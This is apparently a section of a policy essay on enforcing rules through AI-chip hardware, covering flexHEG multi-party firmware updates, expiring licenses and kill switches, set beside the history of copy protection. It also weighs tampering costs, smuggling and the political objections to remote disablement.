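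*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that no single party should be able to issue a firmware update. The guarantee processor would hold the public keys of $n$ parties and accept new firmware only if at least $k$ of them had signed it. With five governments and a threshold of three, the processor would install an update once three different governments had validly signed it. The threshold could also depend on the change. Adjusting a number within an agreed range might require a smaller majority than replacing the whole system.

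An update can also change who approves later updates and how many approvals are required, so governments can replace a stolen key. A thief with one government's key has only one of the three signatures he needs, and the other four governments can sign an update that replaces the stolen key. Once a chip installs that update, it no longer accepts the old key. But if the thief collects three keys before anyone notices, he can sign an update that removes the other governments from the list of approvers. A chip that installs his update will reject every later repair from those governments.

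If three governments can update a rule to close a loophole, they can also use an update to create a new one, raise a limit that has become inconvenient, or slow the chips that another country mostly uses. The guarantee processor can check who signed an update, but not whether the update is fair or wise.

For this reason, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major powers to demand a veto. In their basic version, a few states or blocs must all sign every change. This protects each of them from the others, but the rule can then be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept. Agreement would also be slow, which is a problem if an update is meant to fix a flaw that people are already exploiting.

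### Making owners install the update

If a chip only has to attest to what its owner has been doing, the owner can update it whenever he likes, because the attestation shows which version of the rule applied. But if the chip has to enforce the newest rule, updates can't be voluntary, because an owner who prefers the old rule won't install them. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each license specify a minimum firmware version. A chip would stop working if its firmware was older than that or if it had gone too long without a license. The owner can deliver licenses and updates by any route, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. If licenses last three months, he can put off an update for up to three months.

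Aarne and Petrie describe a similar arrangement in which the firmware itself expires. The first versions might last a month, because early firmware is likely to need urgent fixes, and later ones perhaps three months. But if the approvers cannot agree on the next version, every chip locks down when the current one expires. An approver who had secretly found a way around the rule on its own chips could refuse to sign any new version and disable everyone else's chips.

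Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. This creates another weakness. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter rule after new evidence of danger, but some of them also secretly extend the old one. If there are enough of them to authorise an extension, they can keep some of their data centres on the old rule, and the chips there cannot detect that a newer rule exists. Attestation would reveal the old version on any chip the owner presents, but not on one the owner claims was lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that it could not produce two conflicting approvals. They leave the details to further research.

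Owners may also want a limit on what future updates can take away. A chip could have a basic set of permissions that no update can revoke, so that small computations always remain possible. Its rules could also follow a ratchet, which lets them become looser but never stricter. The simplest ratchet is to have no forced updates, since owners will then install only the versions they like. Either limit reduces the regulator's ability to repair the rules, because nobody could force owners to fix a flaw in the permanent permissions or in the first version of a ratcheted rule.

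Revoking a single device is easier. In one version of flexHEG, a chip must get another chip's public key from an outside authority before sending it data. If the authority learned that someone had extracted a device's key, it could stop handing out that device's public key, and other chips would no longer send data to the device. Until then, the attacker could read what neighbouring chips sent to that device, or pass off false data as theirs.

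### How long would new chips take?

Some faults will be in the silicon, and flexHEG itself needs hardware that existing chips don't have. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with integrated flexHEG hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced models. They add two periods together:

| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
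|---|---|---|
| Add the hardware to all leading chip designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Wait for the previous generation to fall out of frontier use | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

The first period is a rough guess, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. The second comes from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, of how quickly new generations of Nvidia chips have outgrown older ones. If makers began serious work in January 2027, the change would be complete between autumn 2030 and late 2034. The change would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because older chips would stay competitive.

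The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long a mistake in the silicon would matter. If the new chips had a flaw in their hardwired license check, the maker would have to correct the design, which might take less time than adding the hardware did, and then wait about three years for the flawed generation to lose its importance. The old chips would still work after that, but they would be too slow, given how many exist, to compete at the frontier.

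Putting the enforcement in a part that technicians can swap would be quicker. One candidate is the network card that connects an AI chip to other servers, because much of the data in a large training run passes through it. Another is the plug-in control module found in some servers, which a data centre can replace without replacing the circuit board. Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of flexHEG could be ready in less than two years and then be added to existing chips. But a part that is easy for an inspector to replace is also easier for the owner to disconnect, so it needs a good enclosure. The control module is also off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

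### What each design could replace

The table applies the five kinds of replacement to the four designs. Some entries follow from how a design works, even where its paper does not discuss the repair.

| | Security module (CNAS) | Firmware licensing | Embedded off-switches | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the license-checking key sits | The summary doesn't specify | In firmware that the maker has signed | In the chip's wiring | In the guarantee processor, which holds several parties' keys |
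| One chip's key or permission | Regulator or maker stops renewing its license | Regulator stops renewing its license | Regulator stops renewing its licenses | An authority stops other chips from sending it data |
| Firmware | Maker signs an update, and the chip stops without it | Maker signs an update, but the owner has to install it | The blocks have none | Enough of the approving parties sign, and old versions expire |
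| Signing key, if stolen | No remedy in the summary | Maker can put a new license key in new firmware; Petrie proposes joint signing by regulators | No replacement; Petrie proposes joint signing, secure storage and separate batches | The remaining parties can vote in a new key if the thief has too few |
| Silicon | New chip | New chip | New chip | New chip, or a new plug-in part in some versions |
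| The rule itself | New firmware or different license terms | New firmware or different license terms | Only who gets licenses, and for how much work | Any rule the hardware can check, if enough parties sign |

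## Where does the comparison between copy protection and AI chips hold, and where does it fail?

All four designs try to keep a rule in force on a chip whose owner may want to break it. Film studios and player makers tried to do the same with discs for more than twenty years, and people copied the films anyway. Someone who knows that history could argue as follows:

1. The adversary holds the device and can work on it for as long as he likes.
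2. One breach serves everyone, because whoever finds a way in can share it.
3. A repair needs the cooperation of the device's holder, who doesn't want the repair.
4. Rules that chips enforce will therefore fail, as copy protection did.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) comes close to this argument in his review of two early proposals, one from CNAS and one from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He calls the idea conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), the industry's usual name for copy protection. He expects repairs to be harder than ordinary software updates because the chips will be in an adversary's hands. He therefore thinks the mechanism would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value, though he doesn't say that this is impossible.

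The conclusion depends partly on what counts as failure. BD+ protected some films through their best weeks of sales, which was worth money to the studios even though people copied the films later. A government might also benefit from a chip rule that holds for only two years.

### Who holds the chip?

A smuggler who buys AI chips through a shell company has the same freedom to experiment as the owner of a disc player. But a customer who rents computing from a cloud company never touches the chip. The cloud company could cheat, but it would risk losing its customers, buildings and future chip orders. CNAS says the necessary defences depend on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial.

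AI chips are also much rarer than disc players. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, and each typically has more than 100,000 advanced chips. Inspectors could visit the largest data centres, whereas nobody could have searched five million homes for modified DVD players.

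Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should aim for chips that show evidence of tampering rather than wait for chips that nobody can tamper with. Ansari expects different attacks from different adversaries. A company that wants to avoid license costs will mostly look for weak firmware or disguise its work, and signed firmware can prevent much of that. A well-funded criminal group might try to learn a chip's keys from its power use. A state could cut chips open in a specialised laboratory and edit their circuits. Against companies and criminal groups, the protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against a state, it has to ensure that tampering leaves marks an inspector can find later, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for signs of cheating at nuclear sites.

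Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has tampered with 100 of his 10,000 chips. If inspectors choose 300 at random and can recognise tampering, the chance that they find at least one of the 100 is about

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

At ten minutes per chip, checking 300 chips takes 50 hours. An owner who had tampered with only ten chips would escape detection about three times in four, but ten chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

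Inspection works only where inspectors are allowed in, and only while the chips are there. The IAEA operates with the consent of the states it inspects, and a state that has bought smuggled chips is unlikely to let anyone inspect them. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A second visit would have revealed that the chips were missing, but not where they had gone. Evidence of tampering is therefore useful in declared data centres but much less useful against smuggling.

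A state is also a far stronger opponent than the hobbyists and the small company in Antigua that defeated AACS. Rohlf expects states to target the mechanism's source code and its engineers' devices. The iPhone's Secure Enclave, a security processor, has largely withstood attack, but Rohlf thinks an adversary would invest far more in escaping an export control than in unlocking a phone. Nvidia's 2023 white paper on its H100 generation of chips, which CNAS cites, put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, as Intel and AMD do for their processors.

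Ansari considers supply-chain sabotage the most serious threat from a state. If an agent inserts a weakness during design or manufacture, every chip in the production run will have it. Evidence of tampering would be little help then, because the chips would all look alike and no owner would have opened any of them.

### What is one breach worth?

If someone breaks the copy protection on one film player, they can decrypt a film and put it online, where others can watch it without breaking their own players. Someone who unlocks one AI chip out of 100,000 gets only that chip's computing power, which other people can use only by taking turns. A rule for AI chips can therefore still work after a few breaches, which is why Petrie set out to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, rather than of every chip.

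The method of attack can still spread. Rohlf contrasts two cases. In the first, a programming error lets people run their own code on every chip. In the second, an attacker has to extract a key from each chip separately, using custom equipment; there, each chip could derive a unique key from tiny physical differences that arise in manufacturing. He wants the attacker's cost to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips.

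Some invented figures illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that finding a shared flaw costs $5 million, and using it then costs $10 per chip. Suppose that extracting keys one chip at a time costs $10,000 per chip, with no initial cost. For $n$ chips, the costs in dollars are

$$C_{\text{shared}}=5{,}000{,}000+10n,\qquad C_{\text{separate}}=10{,}000n.$$

| Chips unlocked | Shared flaw (million dollars) | One chip at a time (million dollars) |
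|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 6.0 | 1,000 |

For fewer than about 500 chips, an attacker spends less by extracting each key separately than by exploiting the shared flaw. For 10,000 chips, exploiting the shared flaw is almost twenty times cheaper. It costs $510 per chip, which would add less than 2% to the price of a $30,000 chip, while separate extraction would add a third. A determined buyer might pay even that, so separate keys make unlocking chips much more expensive but may not prevent it. If the first attacker publishes the shared flaw, the next one can unlock 10,000 chips for $100,000.

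Repairs raise the cost of relying on shared flaws. Suppose the chip maker fixes one flaw every six months and can make every chip install the fix. Over a three-year working life, an attacker with 10,000 chips has to pay for six flaws, or about $31 million. This is still less than a third of the cost of separate extraction, but the estimate assumes that the attacker always finds the next flaw in time. If he doesn't, his chips are useless to him until he finds it.

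The figure of $10,000 per chip could be far too high. Ansari thinks editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, even for a state, but gives no measured cost. Such estimates have been badly wrong before. Chuang and colleagues monitored a server's memory connection at less than a hundredth of the cost that earlier researchers had estimated, and it took them fifteen minutes or less. At fifteen minutes each, one person could attack 10,000 machines in about fourteen months of full-time work. Those attacks were on server processors, not GPUs, but they are a good reason to test a chip's resistance to attack before relying on it.

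Giving each chip its own key doesn't guarantee that each chip will need a different attack. Every SGX processor has its own secret, but Foreshadow let people extract attestation keys from unpatched machines with software alone. If a key only unlocks the chip it came from, the attacker has to repeat the work for the next chip, but a key that signs attestations lets the attacker vouch for many other machines until a relying party notices. Embedded off-switches avoid secret keys on the chip, but Ansari doubts that a block of about 40,000 transistors has room for the defences smart cards need against power measurement and voltage manipulation.

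The nearest precedent on GPUs is the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in February 2021. Miners were buying up graphics cards during a shortage, and Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers. Ethereum was then the most popular cryptocurrency to mine on GPUs, so Nvidia sold cards that mined it at about half speed and offered miners a separate product line. Besides the test driver that Nvidia released by mistake, miners soon had software that recovered part of the lost speed, and by May 2022 they had a program that recovered all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limit soon afterwards.

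Nvidia's mining limit lasted about fifteen months against people who wanted to make money, and was defeated by software that anyone could use. This supports Rohlf's worry about shared flaws. But Nvidia was protecting its supply to gamers, not national security, so it had less reason to spend heavily on the defence. Its cards also didn't need renewed permission to keep running, so a miner whose card worked at full speed could keep the same software.

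### Refusing by default

A revoked device keeps working until the updated revocation list arrives. The owner of a PC drive could avoid AACS's updated lists by never inserting a new disc. The owner of an AI chip can avoid updates even more easily by keeping the chip in a building with no outside connection and running it on an old list until it wears out.

Unlike a revocation list, which must reach the chip to disable it, an expiring license stops the chip unless somebody supplies a new one. Suppose smugglers take a chip at a random moment and the regulator learns of it at once. If licenses last 90 days and the smugglers have no spare licenses, the chip will work for 45 days on average and 90 at most. With a revocation list that never arrives, it could work for the rest of its three-year life.

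| | Revocation list | Expiring license |
|---|---|---|
| What the enforcer has to deliver | News of each ban, to every device that must act on it | A new license, to every chip that may keep running |
| What happens if nothing arrives | Banned devices keep working | Honest owners' chips stop |
| What a thief can do with the signing key | Ban honest owners' devices | License any chip that accepts the key |

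This weakens the third premise considerably. The chip's holder still has to cooperate, but he has a reason to do so if the regulator refuses new licenses to chips without the latest fixes. CNAS points out that refusing these licenses also strengthens other mechanisms, such as location checks.

A license cannot force the repair of a flaw in the license check itself, because an owner who has found a way around the check no longer needs a license. The regulator may notice that he has stopped requesting licenses, but by then can only send inspectors or refuse to sell him more chips. Expiring licenses therefore depend mostly on one small part of the chip, which designers have to get right the first time. This is close to Rohlf's point about near perfection, although a small part is easier to check than a whole security system.

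### Outages

Chips that stop by default hurt honest owners whenever renewal fails. Suppose every chip has a 30-day license, the renewal dates are spread evenly over the month, and owners renew on the last day. If the licensing server is down for three days, a tenth of the chips will stop. Large training runs need thousands of chips to work in sync, so losing a tenth of them could halt a run.

Any safety margin for honest owners also gives smugglers some extra time. If owners renewed their licenses ten days early, they could keep their chips running through an outage of up to ten days, but a stolen chip would then have 20 days left on its license on average, compared with 15 before.

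The RAND proposal reduces the harm in another way. Ansari reports that an unlicensed GPU would run at 1% of its normal performance. This is a little like Intel On Demand, through which Intel charges customers to switch on extra features in their processors. At that speed, 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 100. An honest owner whose license had lapsed could probably still run diagnostics and load a new license, unlike the owner of a PC that has blocked its own boot program.

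Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, helped write the RAND proposal but is cautious about such mechanisms. The proposal says that they need more research before anyone can rely on them when an adversary has physical possession of the chips, and that the H100's existing security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. In separate work that Ansari quotes, Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield call control of computing power a particularly important approach to AI governance, but warn that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench existing inequalities of power.

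Supporters can partly answer this objection by keeping the rule narrow. A license can allow a certain amount of work without revealing what the work is, and O'Gara and colleagues argue that rules aimed at high-end AI chips need have little effect on other computing. A narrow rule does more to protect privacy than to change the balance of power, because somebody still decides who gets a license.

### Coercion

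Whoever issues licenses can withhold them for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance during a trade dispute. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, not technical. Many states will refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government can disable, and even the IAEA has no power to switch off a nuclear plant. Making the chip more secure does not remove this objection, and it gives the licensing government more leverage because the importing country is less able to bypass the restriction.

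Several governments could issue licenses together, but the number of signatures required determines how many governments it takes to block a license. If five governments take part and all five must sign, any one of them can disable a rival's chips by refusing. If three signatures are enough, it takes three refusals. If one is enough, all five must refuse in order to cut off a country, but any of the five can license chips that the other four consider smuggled. In general, when $k$ of $n$ governments must sign, it takes $n-k+1$ refusals to stop a chip.

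Ansari mentions proposals to require consensus among several countries before anyone disables chips, but notes that nobody has worked them out in detail. Expiring licenses complicate this, because a government can disable chips just by letting their licenses lapse. The governments could agree that licenses renew automatically unless a majority objects, but then, as with a revocation list, a majority would have to act in time to stop a smuggler.

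CNAS says that licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down at will, and it does not advocate such a power. A licensed chip keeps working until its license expires, whatever the issuer does in the meantime. A yearly license therefore gives the owner time to negotiate or find other chips. Shorter licenses are less reassuring, and a daily one gives the issuer something very close to an off-switch.

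### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, rejects kill switches. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them a permanent flaw and a gift to hackers. David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, published it in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). He therefore had to reassure customers and officials in China as well as respond to proposals in Washington.

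Reber argues that a control built into every chip creates a single point of failure, and notes that Nvidia's GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. He compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. He cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users didn't trust it.

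The leak of HDCP's master key supports his argument about a single point of failure. An attacker with a stolen license key could unlock chips, and one with a stolen firmware key might be able to stop them all. Either attack would work whether or not the owners knew about the mechanism when they bought the chips. Joint signing and separate keys for different batches reduce the risk but don't remove it.

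His other arguments are weaker against the published designs. He objects to controls that disable GPUs without the user's knowledge or consent, but a buyer would know from the start that a chip needed a license. The Clipper chip let the government read private messages, but a license need not give anyone access to the owner's data. Eight months earlier, CNAS had named the Clipper chip as something to avoid. CNAS wants these mechanisms primarily on AI chips for data centres, which would leave out most GPUs in scanners and cars. However, a hospital that rents computing in a data centre could still lose access to it in an outage.

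Nvidia's mining limit also restricted what buyers could do with their own hardware, which shows that Nvidia has been willing to impose such restrictions when it had a commercial reason. The limit wasn't a secret backdoor, because Nvidia had announced it and it could not switch a card off remotely.

### What would make an owner accept an update?

AACS LA could count on people accepting new revocation data and player updates because they wanted to see new films. Owners of AI chips don't depend on new material in this way, because they can train one model after another on data they already have.

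Nvidia could encourage owners to update by offering faster drivers, support for new AI software, and warranty repairs only to chips with current firmware. Customers who rent computing might insist on an attestation that the chips have the latest security fixes. Owners who plan to buy the next generation of chips also have a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia. These incentives would probably all work on an established cloud company, but none would have much effect on a smuggler, who can do without a warranty and may be content to run old software for three years. Only an expiring license would let the regulator restrict the smuggler's use of the chips, provided that he hasn't broken the license check.

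Chip makers also need a reason to build the mechanism and keep repairing it. CNAS suggests that the US Commerce Department reward them through export licenses. The department could normally approve sales to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam if the chips can verify their location, and normally refuse the sales if the chips can't. A chip maker that let its security lapse might then lose sales in those countries. CyberLink had no comparable reason to refuse outdated machines.

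O'Gara and colleagues hope that reliable mechanisms could give chip makers more customers by reducing the need to extend export controls to more countries. They concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls. They also see a commercial use for a mechanism in the chip, which could help Nvidia stop customers from linking many gaming GPUs together for AI training. Some customers have done this in breach of Nvidia's terms of service, and the mining limit served a similar purpose to the mechanism proposed here.

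Protected areas such as SGX enclaves are known generally as trusted execution environments (TEEs). *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, argues that many of the breaks reflect how few customers wanted strong security, not what engineers could build. Flashbots relies on TEEs, so its forum is hardly neutral. Still, Intel did drop SGX's protection against restored data when it moved SGX to servers, so the record may understate what a maker could achieve if it put security first.

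But the owners of AI chips won't create that demand, because they would be paying for a mechanism that lets someone else restrict them. *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this affected flexHEG. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from two charitable funders in November 2024, and an early prototype worked in a demonstration that month. But the post reported that no flexHEG project was active, and that hardware security needs a lot of funding and may not bring in much revenue.

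### Chips outside the rule

The earliest DVD copying programs avoided the encryption by capturing the picture from the video card. The equivalent for AI is training on chips that have no restriction mechanism. Rohlf argues that the mechanism gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it, because an adversary will get computing power in the easiest way available.

"No protection at all" is probably too strong, because unrestricted chips lose value as faster ones replace them. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a generation falls out of frontier use in about three to four years. An adversary with only old unrestricted chips needs more of them, more electricity and more time to do the same work. But newer unrestricted chips may become available, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026)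 argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further.

According to Ansari, governments can require a mechanism in nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies, chiefly TSMC, Samsung and Intel, manufacture them. Ansari's sources disagree about how quickly China is catching up in chipmaking. Ansari adds four years for the most demanding mechanisms to spread widely enough to CNAS's estimate of the development time, which would put them in place five and a half to eight years after serious work begins. That may be too late. Film studios didn't have this problem, because nobody else could release their films on a rival format.

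Chip owners might also spread their work over many small sites, which are harder to find and inspect than one large data centre. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small compared with frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up. If it can, inspectors will lose much of their advantage over AACS LA.

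### What can still be stopped later

Once someone has put a decrypted film online, the studio cannot get it back, even by revoking the player that decrypted it. A chip, by contrast, does its work over time. If smugglers use 10,000 chips for a month before the licenses run out, they get a month's work from the chips and no more. A regulator who acts late can therefore still prevent most of the work the chips would have done over three years.

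But a regulator who stops the chips after a model has been trained prevents only later models. The trained model's weights (the parameter values set by training) are a file that people can copy as easily as a film. Ansari points out that nobody can recall or patch a model once its weights are public.

The length of a license should depend on how long it takes to train a model as well as how long a chip lasts. Suppose a training run takes 100 days. Smugglers who steal chips with fresh 90-day licenses can complete 90% of it. With 30-day licenses, they can complete only 30%. They could save the unfinished model and continue training it, but they would first need to find other chips. However, shorter licenses also give the issuer more power over honest owners and leave those owners less protected against outages.

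Stopping the chips after training can still limit how many users the smugglers serve or how many copies they run at once, because a model needs chips to run. But this restrains them less than preventing the training would, since running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, and those chips could be older ones that never needed a license.
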